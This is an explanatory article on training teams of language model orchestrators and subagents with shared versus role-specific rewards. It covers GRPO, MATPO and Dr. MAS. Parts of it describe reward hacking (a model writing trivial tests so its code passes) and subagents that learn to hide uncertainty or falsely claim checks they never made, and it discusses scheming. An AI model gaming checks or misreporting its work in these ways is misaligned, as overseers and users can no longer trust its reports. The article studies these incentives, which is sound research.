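# Shared and role-specific rewards for orchestrators and subagents in language model training

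## Orchestrators, subagents and end-of-task rewards

Large language models increasingly work in teams. One running copy of a model, the orchestrator, splits a user's task into parts and starts further copies, the subagents, to carry them out. Each subagent works on its own, returns a report and then stops. The orchestrator combines the reports into a final answer. Commercial coding tools already offer this arrangement. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex manages parallel agents and how Anthropic's Claude Code lets users define their own subagents.

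A developer can build such a team with written instructions alone. Some developers also train it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes the choices behind high scores more likely. The grader usually gives a single score at the end of the whole task. By then, several instances (running copies of a model, each with its own context) have made decisions that affected the score, and most of those instances no longer exist. How the developer assigns the score to the instances determines which consequences shape each one's behaviour.

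### One question, four instances

In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to fill in tables of facts by searching as a team. One training question asks for every national park in New Zealand that was active at the end of 2017, with its year of establishment, area, main island and regional councils. The correct table has thirteen rows.

Suppose the orchestrator divides the question by island. It spawns three subagents, one each for the North Island, the South Island and Stewart Island, and writes each a short prompt. The subagents search and read web pages in parallel. If all goes well, the North Island subagent reports three parks, the South Island subagent nine and the Stewart Island subagent one. The orchestrator merges the reports and answers.

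Each instance generates text from its own context, meaning the text it has received or written so far. In Xu and colleagues' system, the orchestrator's context holds the user's question, its own output and the subagents' reports, but not the pages the subagents read. The software also removes the subagents' reasoning from the reports before the orchestrator receives them. A subagent's context holds general instructions, the subtask prompt, its own output and its search results. It includes the user's question only if the orchestrator repeats it in the prompt, and it includes nothing from the other subagents.

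One reason to give agents separate contexts is that search results are long and often irrelevant. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* that these results fill up a single agent's limited context and interfere with its planning. On WideSearch, a benchmark of 200 table-filling tasks, the team of agents that Xu and colleagues trained scored 40.0% on a measure of correct cells, compared with 28.1% for a single agent trained on the same data. But the team averaged 91 turns per task, compared with 7 for the single agent, so some of the gain may come from more searching.

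The separation also makes it hard to work out which decisions, by which instance, caused the final score, a problem called credit assignment. Te Urewera, in the North Island, was a national park until 2014. If the orchestrator leaves the 2017 date out of its prompt, the North Island subagent may find an older page and list Te Urewera as a fourth park. The orchestrator has only the report to go on and may copy the row into its answer. The lower final score doesn't show whether the orchestrator wrote a poor prompt or the subagent searched carelessly. Xu and colleagues list this ambiguity among the limitations of their method.

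### From a final score to a change in the weights

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the context and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The notation $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ stands for the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ under a model with weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts.

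A reward is a score for what the model did. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up rewards, and the return at step $t$ is the total from that step to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose the only reward is a final score $R$. With $\gamma = 1$, the first token of the episode has the same return as the last. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a token 1,000 steps before the end receives less than 1/20,000 of the score. With $\gamma = 0$, only the last token receives any of it.

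Policy-gradient methods turn returns into changes in the weights. The model samples an attempt, and training then shifts the weights to make its tokens more or less probable, according to how well the attempt went. In symbols, the weights move in the direction

$$\sum_t \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to change the parameters $\theta$ to make token $a_t$ more likely given $s_t$. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ measures how much better or worse the outcome was than a baseline. Its sign determines whether the update makes the token more or less likely, and its size scales the update. Text the model did not write, such as a search result, contributes no term to the sum.

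Raw scores would make a poor substitute for advantages, because tasks differ in difficulty. A score of 0.6 on the parks question might be excellent or mediocre. Some methods train a second network to predict the expected score. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work and, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, later applied at larger scale to DeepSeek-R1, does without that network. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's baseline is the average score of the group:

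$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of all $G$ attempts in the group, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a team, one attempt is a team rollout, which is everything its instances generate between the user's request and the final answer.

Suppose four team rollouts on the parks question score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is about 0.22, which gives advantages of roughly 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the tokens of the two better rollouts more likely and those of the two worse ones less likely. If all four had scored 0.6, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

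Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on questions where the attempts barely differ. Four scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 would give the best rollout an advantage of about 1.41, which is higher than the advantage of the rollout that beat its group's mean by 0.3 points. A trivial difference between two teams' tables can therefore change the weights as much as a large one.

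GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter attempts. In longer ones, a wrong tool call at the third turn receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

Xu and colleagues, for example, use a simple score that doesn't grade individual reports. It depends mainly on how well the cells of the final table match a reference answer. They add 0.1 for a valid table format and 0.05 if the team opened at least one web page, and subtract up to 0.1 for excessive length.

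### Weights, instances and teams

In this setting, "agent" can mean a set of weights, one instance running on those weights, or the whole team. The parks example has one team and four instances, but possibly only one set of weights, since the same model can be both orchestrator and subagent under different instructions.

Papers differ in what they count as a separate agent. Xu and colleagues count each instance as one, although all instances share weights. *AOrchestra* (2026) treats a subagent as a tool, so delegating a subtask is one of the orchestrator's actions, alongside acting directly and finishing. In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), one shared policy plays every role, and the whole process counts as a single trajectory that training can optimise end to end.

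These choices matter because only the weights carry anything from one task to the next. The North Island subagent ends once it has reported, and no later update can change what it did. Training changes the weights, so "a subagent learns to check dates" is shorthand for a change in how future instances, which start from the new weights, behave when they receive a subagent's instructions.

### When a subagent's episode ends

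In training, an episode need not end when a subagent's run is over, even though the run has a clear beginning and end and its context then disappears.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training could produce deceptive models, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever natural-seeming unit a developer chooses to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the period whose consequences training directly pressures a model to take into account. A model can ignore everything after that period without training actively penalising it. Carlsmith notes that the two are often related but can differ. To find out how long the incentivized episode is, he recommends first examining the training process in detail, and also running experiments.

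A shared outcome reward gives every trained instance the score of the final result. If the North Island subagent writes an accurate report and the orchestrator then copies two figures into the wrong columns, the score falls, and training discourages the tokens of the accurate report along with everything else in that rollout. The subagent's incentivized episode therefore lasts until the final answer, even though its context ends with the report, because later events can change the update to its tokens.

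A subtask reward can make that episode shorter. If a grader scores the North Island report against the facts before the orchestrator uses it, the orchestrator's later mistakes don't affect the update to the report's tokens. But if the grader waits to see whether the report helped the orchestrator, the score again depends on what the orchestrator does later, even if the developer still calls it a subtask reward.

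### Myopia and the subagent's horizon

An agent's horizon is how far ahead, and through which later instances, the consequences of its actions count towards its reward. An agent is myopic when its training leaves later consequences out of that reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines myopic optimisation as training on the reward for the next action alone, which is equivalent to setting $\gamma = 0$ in the formula for the return. For a subagent, the subtask is a more useful unit than the single action. A subagent that is myopic at the level of the subtask can still plan a twenty-step search, but nothing that happens after it reports back counts towards its reward.

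If the end-of-task score is the only reward, a subagent whose horizon ends before the score arrives gets no training signal. Shortening the horizon this way therefore requires another reward, and someone has to decide what makes a subagent's report good.

Farquhar and colleagues study a safety problem called multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. In one of their experiments, a model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, which made them trivial to pass. Training that rewarded each step separately did not produce this strategy.

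A shared outcome reward could similarly train subagents to hide uncertainty from the orchestrator, without anyone asking for it. Suppose the orchestrator leaves a cell blank whenever a report expresses doubt about a figure. A blank cell earns no reward and a guess is sometimes right, so teams whose subagents present guesses as facts will score higher on average, and training would reinforce their reports. A person reading a single report might not notice the hidden uncertainty.

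Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally, for their formal model, that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward in its episode, whereas an agent trained with their myopic method has no incentive to control anything beyond the current step. They note that removing an incentive does not guarantee that the behaviour never appears, and that a single dishonest step can still earn a high reward. Myopic training may also reduce performance, because agents learn useful behaviour from longer horizons too. In the parks example, a shared outcome reward would favour reports that give areas in the units the table needs.

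Setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0 is not always enough to make training select for myopic behavior. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested agents on a prisoner's dilemma in which each round is played against the agent's own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward in the current round and improves its position in the next. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ should always defect, and simple policy-gradient learners did. But some agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, cooperated almost 90% of the time. An outer loop that repeatedly copied the best-performing learners could also lead to cooperation.

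*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that can model the consequences of deploying its own predictions, but whose training never uses those consequences as feedback. Similarly, a subagent could know that an orchestrator will read its report, and predict what will happen as a result, without having been rewarded for bringing that result about.

### What a developer has to choose

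A developer who trains a team must decide which roles to update. Xu and colleagues update the orchestrator and the subagents in the same run, as do Mo and colleagues. *E³-Orch* (2026) updates only the orchestrator and treats the frozen subagents as part of its environment, as Moonshot AI did for the Agent Swarm in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Training only the orchestrator does not change the subagents, so they keep whatever habits their earlier training gave them.

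The orchestrator and subagents may share weights or have their own. Mo and colleagues use one model for both roles, partly because running several models at once requires more computing infrastructure. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) instead describes a separate model trained to direct a group of much larger ones. Shared weights make it harder to give the roles different horizons, because an update in response to a subagent's report also changes the model that will later act as orchestrator.

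A shared outcome reward needs only one grader and rewards every trained instance for the result the user cares about. A role-specific reward, computed differently for orchestrators and subagents, can distinguish a bad prompt from a careless search, but only if the developer can measure each role's work. This is feasible for the parks question because a grader can check the North Island rows against a reference table. Many subtasks have no such reference. Mo and colleagues treat their subagents' subtasks as unverifiable for this reason and score only the final answer.

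## How one final reward updates every instance

A shared outcome reward is the simplest way to score a team. Its effect on each instance follows from the probability that the model produces a given team rollout.

### The probability of a team rollout

Number the instances in the parks example from 0 to 3, with the orchestrator as instance 0. Let $a_t^k$ be the $t$-th token that instance $k$ generates, and $s_t^k$ its context just before that token. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for a team with $K$ subagents, the probability of the whole rollout $\tau$, given the user's question $q$, is

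$$P_\theta(\tau \mid q) = E(\tau)\,\prod_{k=0}^{K}\,\prod_{t=1}^{T_k} \pi_\theta(a_t^k \mid s_t^k).$$

Here $T_k$ is the number of tokens that instance $k$ generates, and $E(\tau)$ is the probability of everything that comes from outside the model, such as search results. The product already includes the probabilities of subtask prompts and reports, because the orchestrator generates the prompts and subagents generate the reports. The software only copies this text from one context to another, so it needs no additional factors.

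### From the product to the update

Training tries to raise the expected score, $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau \mid q)\,R(\tau)$. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, and $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(\tau \mid q) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau \mid q)\big].$$

No one could compute the sum over all possible rollouts, but a developer can estimate the expectation by sampling a few. The logarithm then turns the product into a sum. The weights don't affect $E(\tau)$, so its gradient is zero and it drops out:

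$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{k=0}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^k \mid s_t^k)\Big].$$

Mo and colleagues derive the same result for their planner and workers, which correspond to the orchestrator and subagents here.

The score $R(\tau)$ is outside both sums, so the same number multiplies the gradient of every generated token. This includes tokens in the orchestrator's first line of planning, each subagent's search queries, and the reasoning that a subagent never sends to the orchestrator.

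Subtracting a fixed baseline $b$ from the score reduces the random variation between samples without changing the expected update. The probabilities of all rollouts add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the expected value of $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta$ is zero, and so is $b$ times that value. GRPO's baseline is the group's average score, which is not quite fixed because it includes each attempt's own score. This shrinks the expected update slightly without changing its direction, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the relative weight of different questions.

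The software stores each instance's context as one sequence and masks the text that the instance didn't write, so that this text is excluded from the update. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) masks system prompts, tool results and messages from teammates.

A subagent's report appears in both the subagent's training sequence and the orchestrator's. Training masks the orchestrator's copy, so the report's tokens contribute to the loss only in the subagent's sequence. If the subagent is frozen, they don't contribute at all. *PARSER* (2026), for example, trains only a lead agent and masks everything its frozen subagents find.

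### A false report in a winning team

Suppose the model attempts the parks question four times, and a grader gives 1 for a fully correct table and 0 for anything else. If two of the four teams succeed, the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each successful team and −1 for each failed one.

| Team | North Island subagent's report | What the orchestrator did | Score | Advantage |
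|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three correct parks | Merged the reports correctly | 1 | +1 |
| B | Te Urewera as a false fourth park | Checked the date and removed the row | 1 | +1 |
| C | Three correct parks | Put two areas in the wrong rows | 0 | −1 |
| D | Te Urewera as a false fourth park | Copied the row | 0 | −1 |

Training makes the false report in team B more likely and the accurate report in team C less likely. Across the four teams, accurate and false reports each received one positive and one negative advantage, so this group contains no evidence that accurate reports are better.

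Suppose half of all North Island reports are accurate, and that teams win 70% of the time with an accurate report and 30% of the time with a false one. With the same mean and standard deviation, accurate reports have an average advantage of +0.4 and false ones −0.4. The expected update therefore favors accurate reports, even though training discourages three in ten of them. The main problem with a shared score is noise, which more samples reduce, so a training run needs enough rollouts to average it out.

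In one experiment, training on a shared reward apparently didn't make subagents' reports more helpful. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained teams of an orchestrator and subagents to answer difficult questions by searching the web. A separate language model judged whether each subagent's report was helpful, neutral or harmful. Before reinforcement learning, 27.1% of reports were helpful and 12.9% were harmful. After joint training on a shared score, 21.2% were helpful and 13.8% were harmful, and the teams' accuracy had fallen from 72.5% to 71.0%. Shared credit doesn't fully explain the lower accuracy, because training the orchestrator alone reduced it further, to 70.4%, while barely changing the share of helpful reports.

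### MATPO

Mo and colleagues' algorithm, Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization (MATPO), applies this gradient to a single model that plays both roles. One training step works as follows:

1. The model attempts each question several times as orchestrator. Whenever it delegates a subtask, the software starts a subagent within that attempt, and the subagent searches the web and returns a summary.
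2. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compares the orchestrator's final answer with a reference answer, and the software computes one score for the attempt.
3. The software turns the scores of all attempts at the same question into advantages, and copies each attempt's advantage to its subagents.
4. The software combines the orchestrators' and subagents' sequences into one batch, masks the text they didn't generate, and updates the shared weights.

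In slightly simplified notation, step 4 maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\min\big(\rho_{ij}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{ij},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right],$$

where $G$ is the number of teams and $N_i$ is the number of tokens that team $i$ generated, across all its instances. The ratio $\rho_{ij}$ compares a token's probability under the current weights with its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1, which keeps updates small. The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ has an index for the team but none for the instance or its role.

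Zhang's survey of orchestration traces lists MATPO among methods with role-specific rewards, and describes its planner and worker as receiving role-specific advantages. The MATPO paper contradicts this. Its reward is a single number for the whole team:

$$R = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{format}.$$

Accuracy is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The format term averages two tool-call success rates, one for the orchestrator and one for its subagents. Both roles receive the same reward, so a subagent's malformed search call also lowers the reward for the orchestrator's tokens.

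Mo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require several linked facts. They compared MATPO with ordinary GRPO training of a single agent on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Single agent, GRPO | Team, MATPO |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA-text (103 general assistant questions) | 32.16% | 42.60% |
| WebWalkerQA (questions about websites) | 30.14% | 33.00% |
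| FRAMES (questions needing several sources) | 56.22% | 63.64% |

The average relative improvement is 18.38%. The single agent's accuracy on GAIA-text and FRAMES fell after training step 120, while the team's kept rising.

These results show that a team can learn from one shared score, but not that sharing the score is better than dividing it, because the experiments include no team with another form of credit and none with frozen subagents. The team could also delegate further searches when a search tool returned poor results, and Mo and colleagues suggest that this explains its steadier progress.

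Some of the gain depended on the messages between instances. Accuracy rose substantially when the software repeated the user's original question in each subagent's instructions. In the parks example, this would have supplied the 2017 date even if the orchestrator left it out. Mo and colleagues also found cases where the orchestrator identified a problem in a report, dropped its objection and then searched in the wrong direction. They suspect this happened because the reports were formatted as user messages, which the model may tend to accept.

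### Counting teams or counting rollouts

In one sentence, the MATPO paper describes normalizing over every orchestrator and subagent rollout, but in its formula and its description of the implementation, normalization is over teams. The two methods give different updates whenever teams differ in size.

Suppose a winning team has an orchestrator and five subagents, making six rollouts, and a losing team has an orchestrator and one subagent, making two. Averaging over teams gives a baseline of 0.5 and advantages of +1 and −1. Averaging over rollouts gives a baseline of 6/8, or 0.75, and advantages of about +0.58 for each instance in the winning team and −1.73 for each instance in the losing team.

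If the small team had won instead, the rollout baseline would be 0.25 and the winners would get +1.73. That is three times what the large team got for winning, because the teams differ in size, although a correct answer is worth the same to the user in both cases. The team baseline would still be 0.5.

Team size can also affect the update when the software adds up the gradients. If every rollout counts equally, a team of six has three times as much influence on the model's weights as a team of two. Jha and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the tokens in each team and then over teams, and the factor $1/N_i$ does the same in MATPO. The drawback is that each token in a large team has less influence than a token in a small one.

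### Why plain GRPO can be unstable for teams

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with using a single baseline for the whole team. In the paper, an "agent" is a role, such as searching or answering, that may act several times in one rollout. Every agent in a rollout receives the same final score, so two agents' average scores can differ only if one of them acts more often in winning or losing rollouts.

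If four of five rollouts win and one loses, the mean score is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each winner has an advantage of +0.5 and the loser has −2. Suppose the search role acts once in each winning rollout but four times in the losing one, because the team keeps looking for an answer. Half of the search role's actions then have an advantage of −2. The average squared advantage is 1 across the five rollouts but about 2.1 across the search role's actions, so its updates are larger and more erratic than the normalization is designed to produce.

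Feng and colleagues show that, apart from a correction term they expect to be small, the average squared size of role $k$'s gradient is multiplied by

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over rollouts, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the same statistics over role $k$'s actions. Their remedy, also called Dr. MAS, is to use each role's own statistics:

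$$\hat{A}_{i,k} = \frac{R_i - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

If a role acts four times in a rollout, that rollout's score counts four times in the role's mean. In the example, the search role has four actions with a score of 1 and four with a score of 0. The mean and standard deviation of these scores are both 0.5, so the actions that scored 1 get an advantage of +1 and those that scored 0 get −1.

Feng and colleagues tested two kinds of team. In the mathematics team, a solver proposed answers and a verifier accepted them or asked for another attempt. In the search team, the verifier was more like an orchestrator because it decided whether to call a search agent or an answer agent. They trained each team at two model sizes, both with shared weights and with a separate model for each role.

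Plain GRPO failed most severely in the search team with separate seven-billion-parameter models. The size of the search agent's gradient rose above 80, and the calculation then failed numerically. The team learned to stop calling the search agent. Its average accuracy over 16 attempts per question was 28.0%, compared with 43.8% with Dr. MAS and 42.1% for a single agent. Using each role's own mean with the common standard deviation gave 39.1%, and using the common mean with each role's own standard deviation gave 42.9%, so the choice of standard deviation mattered more than the choice of mean.

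That one collapse accounts for much of the headline result, a 15.2% relative improvement on search. In the other three search settings, Dr. MAS gained about 1 to 2.4 percentage points. Its gains in mathematics were more even, at 2.2 to 4.5 points.

The mismatch between roles also can't explain the largest spikes by itself. In a group of five, a score can be at most two standard deviations from the mean. The multiplying factor is therefore at most 4, and the typical size of a gradient can at most double. Something else must have grown too, such as the gradients of the log-probabilities. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't remove every source of instability.

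Dr. MAS also does not solve credit assignment, because it changes the strength of the update but not its sign. A score of 1 is above a role's average unless all of that role's scores are 1, so Dr. MAS still reinforces the false report in team B.

### Longer rollouts and larger teams

Zhang argues that one shared score becomes less informative as rollouts get longer, because the score reflects every decision and each decision's effect becomes harder to separate from the rest. Zhang presents this as an informal observation and doesn't prove it or estimate how quickly it happens.

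As a simple model, suppose the score is the sum of $n$ independent, equally important decisions. Each decision accounts for $1/n$ of the variance in the score, and its correlation with the score is $1/\sqrt{n}$. This correlation is about 0.32 for 10 decisions and 0.03 for 1,000. The number of rollouts needed to detect one decision's effect grows roughly in proportion to $n$. Real decisions are neither independent nor equally important. For example, one warning from a subagent may save an entire task, while hundreds of routine steps make little difference.

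Zhang cites the instability in Dr. MAS as evidence for the argument, but the evidence is weak because Feng and colleagues attribute the instability to mismatched normalization, and their search teams took at most four turns. If the argument is right, though, results from short rollouts may overstate how well a method works on long ones. Most of the academic methods in Zhang's survey train on fewer than about 100 steps, whereas Moonshot AI reports up to 1,500 for the Agent Swarm in Kimi K2.5.

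With a shared score, each agent's advantage also depends on its teammates' luck. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) gives more direct evidence on team size by comparing the shared score with an estimate of what the team would have scored without a given agent. The noise in that estimate, as a fraction of the shared score's noise, was 0.41 with three agents, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine. With three agents, a less noisy signal didn't improve learning. With nine, in an experiment where the signals differed only in their noise, the less noisy one beat the shared score in 24 of 30 comparisons. This is the main argument for methods such as Shapley values and counterfactual baselines, which estimate each agent's contribution separately.

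Shared scores have still worked better than this argument might suggest. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective advantage, and cites earlier research on the video game StarCraft in which agents trained only on the team's reward performed as well as those trained with methods that divide credit among agents.

Jha and colleagues also gave every token its team's advantage, in groups of four small models with no orchestrator. Each model started with one number, and the group succeeded if any member submitted all four in order. The shared reward was noisy, but it rewarded models for helping their teammates, and the groups succeeded 93% of the time. When each model was rewarded only for its own list, the groups succeeded 13% of the time, because sending a number to the others earned the sender nothing.

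## Whose consequences a subagent learns to weigh

A shared outcome reward scores a subagent on the team's final answer, which may come minutes or hours after the subagent's own work ends. The score therefore also depends on the actions of other instances, including some that start after the subagent has ended.

### How far the final score reaches

Let $h$ be everything in the North Island subagent's context just before it writes its report, $y$ the report, and $R$ the team's final score. Over many rollouts that reach the same context, the score attached to a particular report averages out to $\mathbb{E}[R \mid h, y]$. Subtracting the average over all the reports the subagent might have written gives the report's expected advantage:

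$$A(h,y) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h, y] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid h].$$

The South Island subagent works in parallel and never sees this report. That subagent's luck affects both terms equally and cancels out, so it adds noise to single updates without favoring one report over another.

A subagent's report can change later decisions. Suppose the North Island subagent reports that Te Urewera lost its national park status in 2014. The orchestrator may respond by spawning another subagent to check the dates of the South Island parks, and that subagent may remove a wrong row. The final score rises, and training reinforces the sentence about Te Urewera, even though nobody had asked the North Island subagent about the South Island and it stopped before the check began. It can only affect later decisions through something it leaves behind, which is usually its report but could also be a file in systems with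 a shared workspace, such as *Avalon-M1*.

The model samples each report at random given $h$, so a difference between two reports' average scores reflects the reports' effects rather than factors that happen to accompany them. The formula doesn't depend on when the subagent stopped, so if a subagent ran for ten seconds at the start of a five-hour task, its tokens would still receive the score from the end of the task.

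If a grader instead computes a subtask reward from the report alone, the horizon ends with the report. The reward window sets the subagent's horizon, and the instance's lifetime does not. (Shared weights can carry habits from one role to the other, which is a separate effect.)

### Two reports on the same subtask

Suppose the North Island subagent writes one of two reports, each half the time. Report A scores 0.9 on the subtask, and teams that receive it succeed 60% of the time. Report B scores only 0.7, but its teams succeed 80% of the time. Before division by the standard deviation, the expected advantages are:

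| Report | Subtask score | Final success | Advantage under a subtask reward | Advantage under a shared outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 60% | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 80% | −0.1 | +0.1 |

A subtask reward makes report A more common, and a shared outcome reward makes report B more common.

The shared signal is weaker because a team either succeeds or fails. The standard deviation is 0.1 for subtask scores and about 0.46 for final outcomes. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the expected advantages are ±1 for subtask scores and about ±0.22 for final outcomes. When one team receives report A and another receives report B, B's team alone succeeds in 32% of pairs and A's team alone in 12%. In the other 56%, both teams get the same result, which gives no evidence about which report is better.

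Report B could be the better report. Perhaps report A has every fact right but gives the areas in long paragraphs, and the orchestrator often copies the wrong area. Report B omits one regional council, with a note that it is missing, and lists the rest in the format of the final table. The orchestrator only has to look up the missing name to finish. The subtask grader took off points for the omission but gave no credit for the layout.

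But report B could also raise the success rate by misleading the orchestrator. Suppose the subagent writes in report B that it confirmed every figure in two official sources, when it opened only one. Orchestrators that read report A spend their remaining budget on checks and often run out before they answer. Those that read report B skip the checks, and since most of the figures are right, more of their tables are correct.

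The success rate is 80% in both cases, so the reward can't distinguish between them. A developer could compare the report's claims with the log of what the subagent did. The developer could also show the orchestrator that log. A report that works because it is clear should still help just as much, while the false claim about two sources would lose its effect.

### Sharing a number when only others benefit

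The best direct evidence about these incentives comes from the teams of equals that Jha and colleagues trained. The agents work at the same time and decide for themselves when to send messages and when to read them. Every member receives the team's reward:

$$R = S \times (1 - 0.25\,u).$$

$S$ is 1 if at least one team member reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is the fraction of the team's total token allowance that its members used. A successful team receives a reward of 0.875 if it uses half its tokens and 0.75 if it uses all of them. A failing team receives 0 regardless of how many it uses. Penalizing token use in failing teams as well would have rewarded them for giving up early.

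Because $S$ depends on the best member, an agent gains as much from a teammate's correct answer as from its own. Jha and colleagues rejected averaging over members, which would have rewarded each agent for its own correct answer and encouraged agents to solve the problem separately.

In one task, four agents pool their private numbers into an ordered list. In the other, they search separate copies of a branching maze of 391 rooms, where any one of them can find the exit alone. Jha and colleagues compared the shared reward with several alternatives, using 32 new problems and six attempts at each:

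| Training | Pooling numbers | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Team before reinforcement learning | 1.6% | 84.9% |
| Shared reward | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward | 12.5% | 90.6% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 34.9% | not tested |
| Shared reward, no messages | not tested | 70.3% |
| Best of four agents trained alone | not tested | 80.2% |

Under the individual reward, an agent was rewarded only if its own list was correct or it reached the exit itself. The imitation condition trained the model to reproduce everything that successful teams wrote, including redundant messages, and used nothing from failed teams. It used as many team attempts as the shared reward did, so a supply of good examples can't explain the gap between 35% and 93%.

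In number pooling with individual rewards, every agent would do better if all of them shared, but each does better still by waiting for the others to share. Late in training, three quarters of the failed teams included an agent that never sent a message. The proportion of agents that read their messages before sending anything rose to 48%.

Under the shared reward, that proportion fell from 20% to 0.4%. Most teams settled on one broadcast per agent, and their failures now usually happened because an agent received all four numbers but wrote one down incorrectly. The habit of broadcasting once partly transferred to larger teams. The shared-reward teams beat both alternatives by more than 50 percentage points with eight agents and by about 18 with twelve. With sixteen agents, all three struggled.

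### Why the maze gave a different result

Jha and colleagues explain the tie in the maze by noting that an agent can reach the exit alone, so reports from teammates help it earn its own reward. This is a better explanation of why an agent would read messages than of why it would send them, because at most one agent per team earned the individual reward, and telling a teammate which branches are empty could help that teammate reach the exit first.

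The demonstrations may account for the rest. Before reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues trained the maze model on scripted explorers that announced which branch they were taking and reported the ones they had finished. Teams with this training already succeeded 85% of the time, and reinforcement learning added about five percentage points under either reward. Teams trained further on the shared reward kept the same two message formats throughout. An individual reward might weaken the habit of reporting in a longer run, or in one that started without demonstrations. So the tie is weak evidence that the choice of reward doesn't matter when each agent can succeed alone.

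Some agents in the maze also gave false assurances. An agent that had visited every room of a branch never wrongly reported it as empty. Some agents reported a branch as empty after seeing half of it or less, and 13% of those branches contained the exit. In 65% of these false reports, the agent still stated that it had checked every onward door. That statement is part of the scripted format, so the agents probably copied it from the demonstrations rather than inventing it to persuade anyone.

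Teams in which an agent read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams. A shared reward should discourage these reports because they hurt the team. The share of teams affected fell during training, but only from 12% to 10%, with a wide margin of error. In the example of report B, the false claim about two sources helps the team, so a shared reward would make such claims more common.

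### From teams of equals to subagents

One part of the number-pooling result also applies to subagents. When an action helps only through another instance's answer, a reward reinforces the action only if it depends on that answer rather than on the agent's own. A subagent never gives the final answer, so nearly all of its value to the user comes through another instance's answer.

The 13% should not count against subtask rewards in general, though, because the individual reward here ignored messages, whereas a subtask reward grades the subagent's report. Giving each agent a point for sending its number correctly would probably have solved the problem. A subagent also has to return a report, while these agents could stay silent. In the parks example, the equivalent failure would be a subagent that answers its own question well but omits something useful to the others, such as the warning that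 park status can change, because its grader gives no credit for it.

Jha and colleagues used models with 0.6 billion parameters for pooling numbers and 1.7 billion for the maze. They trained each condition only once. The six attempts per problem measure how much one trained model's results vary, but another training run might have produced different results.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has since repeated part of the work. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) is a tutorial on the number-pooling task, with an example that takes about five hours on two GPUs and costs roughly $50. 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a larger run that used the same 0.6-billion-parameter model and the same form of reward. Success rose from 6.6% over the first five updates to 82.3% over the last five of 75, while the tokens each team generated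 fell by 37%.

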